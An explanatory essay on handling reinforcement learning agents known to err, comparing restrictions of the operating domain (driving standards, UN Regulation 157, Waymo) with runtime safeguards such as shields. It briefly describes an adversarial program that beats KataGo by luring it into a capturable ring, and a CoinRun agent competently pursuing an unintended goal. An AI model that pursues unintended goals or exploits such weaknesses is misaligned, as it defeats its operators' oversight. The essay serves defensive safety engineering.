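# What to do when a deployed reinforcement learning agent is known to err: restricting its situations or adding safeguards

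## What it means to know where an agent will err

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which sequence of actions to take. Engineers have applied it to board games, robots, driving, manufacturing and finance, among other things. Companies that operate these agents often know of situations in which an agent is likely to err, but may deploy it or keep it running anyway. They can then keep the agent out of those situations, let it act under a mechanism that can override it, or try to correct the agent itself. Which option is sensible depends a good deal on exactly what the operator knows.

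At each step the agent receives an observation of the state of its environment (for a robot, say, its position, its speed and a camera image) and picks an action. The environment passes into a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number by which the designer scores the step. The learned rule that leads from observation to action is the policy; in many current systems it is a neural network. Training adjusts the policy over many runs, called episodes, so as to raise the expected total reward

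E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Nothing in this procedure rules out a dangerous action. Designers can subtract reward for such actions during training, but according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article, even that gives no guarantee that the trained agent will never choose one.

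### Good on average, bad in places

The E in that expression stands for an average over all possible random outcomes, so a policy can have a high average and still fail badly in a few situations. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a wet ramp on 2 percent of its trips, slips on a quarter of those, and fails on one in a thousand of its other trips. Its overall failure rate is 0.02 × 0.25 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.6 percent, but about five-sixths of the failures happen on the trips that cross a wet ramp.

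Such corners can arise when a situation is rare in training. If the robot met few wet ramps in training, slipping on them barely lowered its average reward, and the policy had few examples to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet. After 300,000 training episodes, it still fell about once in every 110,000 episodes.

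A rare weakness can also be severe. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a setting stronger than any human player. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Amateurs easily beat the attacking program, so it did not win by being better at Go. KataGo learned the game by playing against itself, and in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect, but do not prove, that this kind of practice leaves some positions unexplored.

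Agents can also fail because deployment differs from training. In the video game CoinRun, the player runs from left to right, dodges enemies and collects a coin, which normally lies at the far right end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin. The agent ran competently past it to the end of the level. The reward had been correct, but following either of two rules, "get the coin" or "get to the end", earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned the wrong one. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gave the same result. A modest amount of variety in training was enough to prevent the failure, since agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later coped with coins anywhere.

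*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes an agent that acts incompetently under new conditions from one that competently pursues a goal nobody intended. An operator who mistakes the second for the first may make things worse by improving the agent's planning, which helps it pursue the wrong goal more efficiently.

The reward itself can also be wrong. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to speed because arriving sooner earns its reward sooner. More training on the same reward would only reinforce the speeding. Someone who sees a robot slip on a wet ramp can't tell from the slip alone whether it never trained on wet ramps, trained on ramps with a different surface, or had a reward that favoured speed.

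### The error and the situation

An error is a single event, such as a robot sliding into a railing. An error situation is a class of circumstances that somebody can describe and in which the agent errs more often than elsewhere, such as "wet ramps". The robot in the example crosses three out of four wet ramps without trouble, and whether it errs depends on slope, surface, load, speed and luck. Almost any description an operator writes will therefore include cases that the agent would have handled correctly. Intervening in such a case, or excluding it, is a false alarm. Narrowing the description, say to wet ramps steeper than six degrees, reduces false alarms but leaves out some real errors.

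The car safety standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards in vehicles where no component has broken. It calls a lasting weakness of the design a "functional insufficiency", which leads to a hazard only when a "triggering condition" in the surroundings activates it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The radar has this weakness on straight roads too, but it has no effect there. When a slower car is ahead on a curve, the radar detects it late, the system brakes late and the cars collide. Someone who inspected the radar's performance only on straight roads would not notice the weakness.

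The same vocabulary helps classify what an operator does not know. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the standard's four areas of driving scenarios: known and harmless, known and hazardous, unknown and hazardous, and unknown and harmless. Discovering that the robot slips on wet ramps moves one class of scenarios from "unknown and hazardous" to "known and hazardous". It does not show how many scenarios remain unknown, and the standard covers the evaluation of known and unknown scenarios in separate clauses.

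An operator also needs a written statement of the agent's operating domain, which is the place, time, weather, speed and task for which the operator permits its use. In driving, this is called the operational design domain. A typical example is the domain of Conrad and Schildbach's motion planner, which uses numerical optimisation rather than reinforcement learning. The planner may drive on German motorways, at up to 130 km/h, between −20 and +50 °C, in winds below force 8, on surfaces with a friction coefficient of at least 0.15, and with no pedestrians or cyclists. A system can still err well within such limits. This planner plans six seconds ahead, so a car going too fast may be unable to stop for a stationary queue just beyond that horizon.

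### Three ways of knowing

Operators learn where an agent errs during operation, in tests, or by examining the policy's internals. They can make very different claims about how often it errs and why, depending on how they found out.

Only an error in operation fully proves that the error happens under real conditions. But a single error gives only a rough estimate of frequency. If a fleet has logged one slip in 10,000 trips, the usual 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about one in 400,000 to about one in 1,800. To estimate how often the robot slips on wet ramps, the operator also needs a record of how many wet ramps it crossed without slipping. The log records the circumstances of a slip, but these may not identify the cause. If the robot slipped at dusk on a steep, wet ramp while carrying a full load, that one accident cannot show which of these conditions contributed.

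A tester can separate the possible triggers of an error by sending a robot up the same ramp dry and then wet, with everything else held constant. This identifies the triggering condition, but not yet the fault in the policy that causes the error.

How often an agent fails is harder to establish, and whether a test can measure it depends on how the tester chose the cases. If the cases are drawn at random from realistic conditions, the failure rate in the test is an unbiased estimate, but measuring rare failures takes enormous samples. Uesato and colleagues point out that showing a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes, so a carmaker who wants confidence in fewer than one crash per 100 million miles must drive at least that far. For their humanoid, even 300,000 random episodes, as many as it trained on, would have about a one in fifteen chance of including no falls. A search that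 concentrated on likely failures found a fall after a median of 33 episodes.

A failure found by such a search certainly exists, but the tester can estimate how often it will occur in ordinary operation only by correcting for how the search picked its cases. The 97 percent in Go is KataGo's rate of defeat against an opponent built to steer towards the fatal ring, so it does not measure how often ordinary games get there. Wang and colleagues showed that human experts can carry out the same attack without a computer's help, so the weakness is not limited to games against machines.

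For the robot, the rate of slips due to wet ramps is the product of two numbers:

P(wet ramp) × P(slip, given a wet ramp).

The first depends on the weather and the delivery routes, so a test track cannot measure it. Tests can measure the second quite precisely if the test ramp resembles the real ones.

The remaining way is to look inside the network. *Understanding RL Vision* does this for a CoinRun agent that failed about one level in 200. It traces which image features raised or lowered the network's estimate of success, and can usually explain the failures it examines. It also reports faults that had no consequences. In one case the network responded to a curved shape in the background as if it were a coin, and its estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single step, too briefly to affect what the agent did. An inner fault is therefore a reason to expect an error somewhere, but by itself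 it doesn't show how often, or whether, the error will occur.

This kind of knowledge can be the strongest about why an agent errs, if someone tests the explanation by intervening. The same researchers altered the weights that they believed detected buzzsaws, one of the game's obstacles. Deaths by buzzsaw rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent of levels, while other failures hardly changed. When they made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the figure was 32.20 percent. The explanation was therefore correct but incomplete, because the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

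### Restrict, safeguard or correct

A restriction changes the operating domain to keep the agent out of situations where it errs. If a robot slips on wet ramps, for example, its operator might route it around ramps whenever it rains. To do this, the operator needs a description of the situation that a person or an instrument can check before the robot is on the ramp, but doesn't need to know why the robot slips.

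A runtime safeguard is a separate mechanism that checks the agent while it acts and can block, change or replace its actions. On the robot, it could be a small controller that reduces any commanded speed that is too high for the wheels' grip. A safeguard needs a rule for deciding whether an action is acceptable in the current state. A shield is a type of safeguard that takes this rule from a model of the environment and allows only actions after which the agent can still meet a stated safety requirement. A monitor only estimates during operation whether an error is coming, as Zolfagharian and colleagues' program does, and leaves the choice of action to others. An error that gets past a monitor or safeguard is called a missed alarm. Both also need a fallback for when the agent is not allowed to act, which can be a simple controller, a safe stop (for a drone, perhaps a landing) or a person.

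Correcting an error means changing the agent, which works only if somebody can remove the cause. If wet ramps were rare in training, the operator can train the agent on more of them. If the reward favoured haste, the designer can change the reward. If the camera cannot distinguish wet concrete from dry, neither change will help much, and the robot needs another sensor.

KataGo's history includes examples of a safeguard and a correction. Before Wang and colleagues found the ring attack, they beat a version of KataGo that played without look-ahead search by tricking it into passing too early. They then added a safeguard that left the network unchanged, a fixed rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. KataGo's developer responded to the ring attack by correcting the network through training. From December 2022, a small share of its practice games, at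 first 0.08 percent, started from hand-written positions of the dangerous type. Tseng and colleagues found that new variants of the attack still beat the retrained networks. There is no obvious way to restrict an agent's situations in Go, because the opponent also influences which positions arise.

In practice, operators combine the options. The measures in ISO's standard include system modification, functional restrictions and handing over authority, which correspond roughly to correction, restriction and a human fallback. Patel and colleagues describe modifications, redundant sensors and fail-safe mechanisms such as emergency braking as complementary. The robot's operator might close wet ramps today, fit the speed controller for ramps that get wet during a trip, and retrain the policy for next winter. The options are not always distinct. A lower speed limit on wet ramps is a restriction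 if the operator writes it into the conditions of use, and a safeguard if a separate device enforces it by overriding the policy's commands.

People who disagree about whether to restrict an agent or add safeguards mostly disagree on three questions. The first is whether a person or instrument can tell in time that the agent is in the error situation or about to enter it. A restriction depends entirely on this, and a safeguard that must act before the slip depends on it nearly as much. The second is whether the safeguard and its fallback work when needed, since a robot that stops halfway up a wet ramp may slide back down. The third is what each option sacrifices. With the figures above, 1,000 trips include 20 over wet ramps, 5 of which end in a slip. Closing every wet ramp prevents those 5 slips but gives up 15 deliveries that would have gone well. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how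 bad a slip is and whether there is a dry route.

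## The case for keeping the agent out of the situation

Safety engineers and regulators who prefer restriction base their case on the fact that a robot can't slip on a wet ramp if it never drives up one. A restriction reduces how often the agent enters an error situation. A safeguard or a correction reduces how often it errs once there, so it has to succeed in the circumstances the agent handles badly. It can also have much less time to act. A dispatcher who sees rain in the forecast has all morning to close a ramp, while a device that corrects the robot's wheels as they lose their grip has a fraction of a second.

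Restriction is also quick. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, decides whether its cars are ready for the road. Its staff watch the cars in service for new sources of risk and can respond immediately by suspending part or all of the service. Changing the software takes longer because, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, every safety-relevant update goes through the same kind of analysis as an expansion into a new area. The robot's operator can likewise close the wet ramps this afternoon and spend the following weeks retraining the policy.

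The operator does not need to know why the agent errs. The robot may slip because it rarely trained on wet ramps, because its training ramps had a different surface, or because its reward favoured speed, and closing wet ramps works in all three cases. But the operator does need to know which circumstances trigger the error. If a robot with a full load slips at dusk on a steep, wet ramp, the load may be to blame, and closing wet ramps would then achieve little. A cautious operator can exclude each of these four conditions, even when it occurs alone, until tests show which of them matters. This means losing more deliveries, but it reduces the risk of accidents while the trigger is unknown.

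Automated driving has the most detailed practice, though its rules are not specific to reinforcement learning. Favarò and colleagues present Waymo's criteria as independent of any particular technology.

### What an operator can limit

The simplest limits are on place and time, because a map and a clock are enough to enforce them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, originally covered only three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving a predefined route with fixed end points, and parking in a predefined car park.

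Weather limits require a measurement or a forecast. A speed limit leaves the agent in the situation but gives it more time to react and makes a collision less severe. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 130 km/h needs about 4.7 times as far to brake as one at 60 km/h. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets approval rules for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's help. The manufacturer declares a maximum speed for the best conditions, and the system must select a lower one if the weather or its sensors make that necessary.

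An operator can also withhold particular tasks. The 2023 text of Regulation 157 lets an automated system start an ordinary lane change, such as to overtake, in a car or light van but not in a bus or heavy lorry. Limiting the size of an action permits the task but rules out drastic ways of doing it. During a lane change, the system must aim to add no more than 1 m/s² to the sideways acceleration that the bend in the road already causes. Similarly, the operator of a chemical plant might let an agent move a valve by at most 2 percent of its range at a time. This keeps each error small, though fifty such steps in the same direction would still open a closed valve completely.

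Regulation 157 also limits who may use the system. The driver must sit in the driver's seat with the belt fastened, and within the last 30 seconds the car must have detected at least two separate signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. The system drives no worse when the driver is asleep, but the restriction keeps someone ready to take over from it.

### Writing the domain down

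All these limits belong in the description of the operating domain. Under SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, the domain also includes the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A level 3 system drives within its domain but relies on a person to take over on request. A level 4 system doesn't need that person, and a level 5 system has no domain limits.

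ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides an ordered vocabulary for such descriptions. Its main headings are scenery (such as road types, junctions and surfaces), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, light and data connections) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). The standard also distinguishes the system's domain from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions at the place where somebody wants to use the system. If a campus has icy mornings and the robot's domain excludes ice, the operator needs a plan for those mornings.

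A domain is specific to one system. According to *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024), it changes whenever the sensors or the design change, so an operator who fits a new camera has to review the old description.

A machine can't check a phrase like "bad weather". ISO therefore calls for objective boundaries, and its format provides for inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements. ASAM, a standards association for automation and measuring systems, has a companion project for a format that both machines and people can read, with statements that are measurable and verifiable. An invented entry for the delivery robot, in simplified notation, could look like this:

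```
system    delivery robot, camera B, policy version 12
include   zone = north campus
include   time = 07:00 to 21:00
include   air temperature = 3 to 40 °C
exclude   snowfall > 0 mm/h
exclude   ramp slope > 6° and surface wet
if        surface wet, then speed ≤ 0.8 m/s
define    surface wet = at least 0.2 mm of rain in the last 3 hours
if        any reading is missing, treat as outside the domain
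```

A program can compare each line with a map, a clock, a thermometer and a rain gauge. The definition of "surface wet" is the weakest line, because a lawn sprinkler can soak a ramp on a dry day. The last line prevents a broken rain gauge from opening every ramp to the robot without anyone noticing. The entry doesn't mention loose gravel, so if the program permits whatever the entry doesn't exclude, the robot will drive onto gravel, where nobody has tested it.

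### Before the trip, during it and midway

The first check comes before the agent accepts a task. The dispatch program compares the planned route and the forecast with the entry, and refuses the delivery or picks another route if any line of the entry is not met. A refusal is harmless because the robot is still in its depot. Regulation 157 similarly allows a car's automated system to become active only if, among other things, the driver is available, the self-check has succeeded, the weather and road allow it, and the car is on a permitted type of road.

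During the task, the program repeats the checks with live readings. ISO 34503 does not set requirements for this monitoring, so a manufacturer could describe a domain in the standard's terms and still have no instrument to measure some of its conditions. Under Regulation 157, the system must normally ask the driver to take over as soon as any condition for activation is no longer met.

Acting safely is much harder when conditions change midway. Regulation 157 distinguishes planned events, such as the motorway exit where the car must leave its domain, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. For a planned event, the system must alert the driver early enough that the car could still stop by itself before reaching it. If the driver doesn't respond, the automatic stop normally begins no sooner than ten seconds after the alert, and the car should brake at no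 more than 4 m/s². At a steady 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds and another 160 while braking. The system must therefore alert the driver at least 520 metres before the exit, which is easy with a map. At 60 km/h, 200 metres would be enough.

For an unplanned event, the system must give the alert when it detects the event, however late that is. Suppose the car's sensors detect that the lane markings end 100 metres ahead. At 130 km/h, the car gets there in under three seconds. If it keeps its speed, it then drives for at least seven more seconds without markings before the automatic stop begins. It may slow down, but it is already in conditions that the restriction was meant to keep it out of. Safety then depends on the safe stop or the handover to the driver, as it would with a runtime safeguard.

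An operator can reduce the number of such cases by leaving a margin. If deliveries take 20 minutes, the dispatcher can refuse steep routes whenever rain is likely within the next half hour. The robot can also check conditions again at the foot of each ramp, where it can wait. The European Commission's rules also allow a gradual response, such as temporarily lowering a vehicle's top speed when it reaches the edge of its domain. Margins work best for slow machines that can pause almost anywhere, and less well for a car in the middle lane of a motorway, which has few safe places to wait.

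### Widening the domain in stages

Regulators have also used restriction as the first stage of a longer process. Regulation 157 entered into force on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to it. The original version allowed automated lane keeping only up to 60 km/h, and only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. On a motorway, that speed limit mostly confines the system to traffic jams. The road restriction alone removes most encounters with oncoming cars, crossing traffic and cyclists, which a system would otherwise have to handle reliably before anyone could use it.

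In June 2022, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022), which raised the speed limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. The permitted type of road stayed the same, and only systems with further abilities may use the higher speeds. To exceed 60 km/h, a system must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place, such as the hard shoulder. The manufacturer must also base the declared top speed on how far ahead the sensors reliably detect objects.

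The guarantees are weaker in the wider domain, though. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h or less. At higher speeds, it only has to take measures that make such a collision less likely.

Later changes have also narrowed the domain. Under the 2023 text, a system that detected no vehicle behind it in the next lane could assume that any vehicle just beyond its sensors' range was approaching at no more than 160 km/h. Some cars go faster than that on German motorways without a speed limit. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle.

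According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, requiring systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The draft required manufacturers to describe each system's domain, including its geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other traffic, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe drafts that rely less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and monitoring in service. This approach gives the manufacturer much more say in setting the boundary of the system's domain, but requires it to justify that boundary.

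Waymo's practice shows how a company can restrict where its agent operates and later loosen those restrictions. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company committed to entering new environments only when its safety methods indicated that it was ready. Two years later, its taxi service still excluded freeways and, in dense urban areas, parking lots. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) mentions freeways as a possible later expansion.

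The review that Favarò and colleagues describe has twelve criteria. For one, Waymo uses real and simulated collisions and near-collisions to predict collisions per million miles at each level of severity, and compares the result with a benchmark for human drivers. For another, it tests whether the car avoids collisions that other road users provoke, and compares its performance with a reference model of driver behaviour. Other criteria cover traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop where they shouldn't or get stranded. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but single events have blocked a release or led to restrictions on a service already running.

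A safety board then decides whether to release the new version and under which limits. It can exclude a condition such as denser fog from the domain. It can introduce the version gradually, car by car and city by city, while staff compare its performance with the predictions. It can cap the fleet's total miles, which limits the harm an undiscovered fault can do. It can also divide those miles unevenly between cities, because the same limit on rainfall carries more risk where the weather is less predictable. The robot's operator could similarly open wet ramps to two out of forty robots, for a hundred crossings.

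All of this is Waymo's own account. Favarò and colleagues leave out numerical targets because, they say, industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo examines before it widens the domain, but not what result it would consider good enough.

### Objections to restriction

Some triggering conditions can't be observed beforehand. Regulation 157 lists a load falling from a truck among the unplanned events. For the cruise control whose radar has too limited a view in bends, a map shows the bend in advance but not the slower car in it. Supporters of restriction would use the bend as an early indicator and exclude all sharp bends, even though most are clear. Where there is no such indicator, a lower speed limit at least helps with whatever turns up. Neither remedy covers everything. ISO acknowledges in its standard that no practical definition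 of a domain can be expected to cover every attribute or occurrence in the real world, and it therefore calls for fallback manoeuvres when a system leaves its domain. The objection succeeds on this point, since even a carefully drawn restriction needs a fallback.

Critics can also object that the boundary may not match the situations in which the agent errs. An operator has to define the boundary in terms that people can name and instruments can measure, and a neural network's weakness may not correspond to those terms. The CoinRun agent failed when the coin was not at the end of the level. That is easy to describe afterwards, but a designer listing the game's conditions beforehand might well have left out the coin's position. The robot slips for lack of grip, but its entry refers to rainfall, so the program will close some ramps that have already dried and leave the sprinkler-soaked one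 open.

Supporters can answer that boundaries can be tested and revised. ISO recommends test scenarios both inside and outside the domain, and combined conditions such as "steep and wet" allow a closer fit. Suppose that 8 of the robot's 20 wet crossings per thousand trips are on ramps steeper than six degrees, and that 4 of the 5 slips happen there. Closing only those ramps when wet loses 4 good deliveries instead of 15, but one slip remains. If slips are dangerous, the operator can keep all wet ramps closed and accept the lost service. This answer holds only if the operator has found the full extent of the error. The boundary also needs retesting after every retraining, because a new policy may fail in different places, as the retrained versions of KataGo did.

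The remaining objection is that restrictions tend to stay in place. If a robot never crosses wet ramps, the operator has no record of how it would do there, and so no evidence for reopening them, even if a later version of the policy would handle them well. Regulators can counter this by setting a review date. The rule barring buses and heavy lorries from ordinary lane changes came with a note requiring a UN working party to review it before September 2024. The 2025 supplement has a narrower restriction, which allows heavy vehicles to change lanes only on roads where the target lane has a speed limit for all types of vehicle.

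Operators can also collect the missing evidence deliberately. If a retrained robot makes 60 wet ramp crossings in a test without slipping, the operator can be 95 percent confident that it slips on fewer than one in 20 such crossings. The old version slipped on one in four. In ordinary service, 60 wet crossings would take about 3,000 trips, but a tester with a hose and a realistic ramp can do them in a day.

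Evidence about rare and serious errors is much harder to gather, because capping the agent's exposure to limit harm also limits the data. If Waymo capped its fleet at 100,000 miles in dense fog and no serious collision occurred, it could conclude with the same confidence only that the rate was below about one in 33,000 miles. Decisions to widen a domain therefore rely heavily on near-collisions and simulated drives. How soon Waymo could lift a restriction on fog would depend largely on how closely its simulated fog resembled real fog.

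## The case for a runtime safeguard around the agent

If a runtime safeguard stepped in only when the delivery robot was about to slip on a wet ramp, it would prevent the slips and keep the good deliveries that the operator loses by closing every wet ramp. It could also help on the ramp that a sprinkler soaked on a dry day, if it measures wheel grip rather than rainfall. And because the robot would still cross wet ramps, the operator would keep collecting evidence about how well it does there.

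Researchers in control engineering and in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically, also argue that a safeguard can be easier to verify than the agent because it can work with far less information. A network that steers by a camera image of 84 by 84 pixels in 256 shades of grey has 256⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible inputs, so nobody can check its behaviour case by case. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) put a shield on an agent that played Seaquest, a video game in which the player steers a submarine and picks up divers. The agent worked from the full colour image, but the shield needed only the depth, the remaining oxygen and the number of divers on board to make the submarine surface in time. The agent scored as well as before and no longer broke the rules about surfacing.

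A proof about the safeguard also remains valid after the agent is retrained, whereas the boundary of a restriction would need new tests. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield from a safety rule and a model of the environment, neither of which includes the policy, so changing the policy does not invalidate the proof.

A runtime safeguard requires somebody to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. The main kinds of safeguard differ in how much that person must provide and in how much the safeguard guarantees. Nearly all tests of these safeguards have been in simulation, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls the work in robotics and driving so far "first steps".

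### Shields

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank to explain how to compute a shield. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. Under the safety rule, the tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. In the coarse model of the tank, between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. The agent has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the model leaves this out because it doesn't affect the safety rule.

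A program then treats the rule and the model as a game. The agent picks valve settings, and an imaginary opponent picks any flows that the model permits. The program first marks every state in which the agent has already lost, such as an overflowing tank. Next it marks every state in which the opponent can force a loss whatever the agent does, and it repeats this step until it finds no more. The states left over are the winning states, from which the agent can keep to the rule forever. If W is the set of winning states, the shield works as follows:

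allow action a in state s if every next state that the model permits after a lies in W.

Suppose the tank holds 94 litres and the valve is closed. Opening the valve does no harm in the first second, but it must then stay open for three seconds, in which 6 litres may flow in and none out, filling the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also keeps an open valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since three seconds without inflow can drain 3. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

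Planning ahead in this way distinguishes a shield from an alarm that goes off at the limit. A car that must not drive over a cliff has to brake long before the edge, and the backward search finds the last point at which braking can still stop the car in time.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent behind such a shield can't break the rule as long as the real environment does only what the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to, since for each action it forbids, there is some environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which that action could lead to a violation. But the shield doesn't account for how likely that environment is, so it guards against three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow even though that may hardly ever happen.

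Computing a shield gets harder as the model grows. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, and engineers can shrink a model by leaving out features that don't affect safety, such as a drone's destination. Realistic environments may still be too large.

### Masking an action or replacing it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. If it acts before, it masks the unsafe actions. Suppose the robot's policy gives "drive fast" a probability of 0.6, "drive slowly" 0.3 and "stop" 0.1. If the shield masks "drive fast", the other two keep their proportions and rise to 0.75 and 0.25. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a software tool that computes the risk of every action in a simulated environment and gives the agent a mask at each step. Masking leaves the final decision to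 the policy, but it only works if the agent's software accepts a list of forbidden actions.

A shield placed after the agent intercepts each action the agent chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main advantage of this arrangement is that it works with a fixed policy, even one without access to the shield's state. An operator could therefore add the shield to an agent already in service, between the policy and the motors, without changing the network. The shield may have to stay there permanently, though, because an agent trained with it may never have learned to avoid the actions it replaces.

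The difficulty with replacing an unsafe action is choosing which safe one to substitute. If the robot selects "drive fast" on a wet ramp it must climb, "drive slowly" and "reverse" may both be safe, but only driving slowly delivers the parcel. The simplest shield picks a safe action arbitrarily. In a better version, the agent ranks its actions by preference, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

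Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that when a shield waits until the last moment to intervene, the robot may oscillate at the edge of the safe region, as the policy pushes it forward and the shield pushes it back, or get stuck and never finish its task. Their shield checks several steps ahead. If the policy's plan would become unsafe within that horizon, the shield simulates how it and the policy would act together from there and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. In their grid worlds, even a short horizon could be enough to find the best path. Longer horizons take more computing, and the method needs a model that predicts rewards as well as dangers.

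### When some risk is unavoidable

A drone in gusty wind may have no action that is entirely safe, and a shield of the kind described so far would then have nothing to allow. A probabilistic shield accepts a limited risk. Let P_safe(a) be the probability that the agent stays safe for the next h steps if it takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The horizon h might be the length of a flight. Over unlimited time, almost any constant risk would add up to near certainty. One way to set the limit is relative to the safest action available:

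allow action a if P_safe(a) ≥ δ × (the highest P_safe of any action),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the drone can climb, hover or press on, with P_safe values of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80. With δ = 0.97, the threshold is 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.96, and the drone can only climb. With δ = 0.9, the threshold falls to about 0.89, so the drone may also hover. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), which introduced shields with such a setting, δ = 1 keeps only the safest actions and δ = 0 blocks nothing.

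The same δ can give a lenient shield or a very strict one, depending on what it multiplies, so an engineer has to check the definition. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a δ-shield that compares risks and allows an action if δ times its risk is no more than the lowest risk available. The drone's actions have risks of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20. With δ = 0.9, this shield blocks hovering, which has a risk of 0.05, because 0.9 × 0.05 is 0.045, more than the lowest risk of 0.01. Hovering would pass only if δ were 0.2 or less. If one of the actions carried no risk, this version would block every risky action at any δ above zero.

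A fixed safety threshold can rule out every action. If the operator demands a P_safe of at least 0.995, for example, none of the drone's three actions qualifies. The shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) then permits the safest action anyway. A relative threshold always leaves at least the safest action, as that paper points out. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a relative threshold, permitting any action whose P_safe is close enough to the best.

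All of these rules need estimated probabilities. If the robot slipped in 5 of 20 recorded crossings of wet ramps, the usual 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 9 to 49 percent. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its shield from recorded data and uses the worst probabilities in such a range. A shield built this way for the robot would use a slip rate of about 49 percent, and would become less restrictive only as more crossings were recorded.

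A limit on the risk of each action also does not cap the risk of the whole trip. Suppose a shield permits actions with a risk of up to 1 percent, and the agent takes 100 actions that each carry the full 1 percent. The chance that something goes wrong is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. P_safe is calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible after the current step, but at the next step the shield allows another risk on the same assumption. Heck and colleagues prove that δ-shields therefore do not guarantee any limit on the total risk.

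They also prove that no shield can keep the total risk within a limit without interfering with some acceptable policy. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to the east or west ramp, and its operator tolerates a total crash risk of 50 percent. One policy always crashes on the east ramp and drives safely on the west ramp, and another does the reverse, so both stay within the limit. A third policy always crashes on both ramps, so its risk is 100 percent. When the robot is about to crash on the east ramp, the shield can't distinguish the first policy from the third, because it never observes what the robot would have done on the west ramp. The same problem arises on the west ramp with the second policy. If the shield intervenes on either ramp, it interferes with an acceptable policy, and if it never intervenes, it lets the unacceptable one through.

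Engineers therefore have to give up either some safety or some of the agent's freedom. The "optimistic" shield that Heck and colleagues propose allows every acceptable policy but also some unacceptable ones. Their "pessimistic" shield always keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their tests it permitted the same actions as a shield that tolerates no risk. A more useful compromise starts by permitting only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's choices. It permits each logged choice only if, with it included, the worst possible combination of permitted choices stays within the limit.

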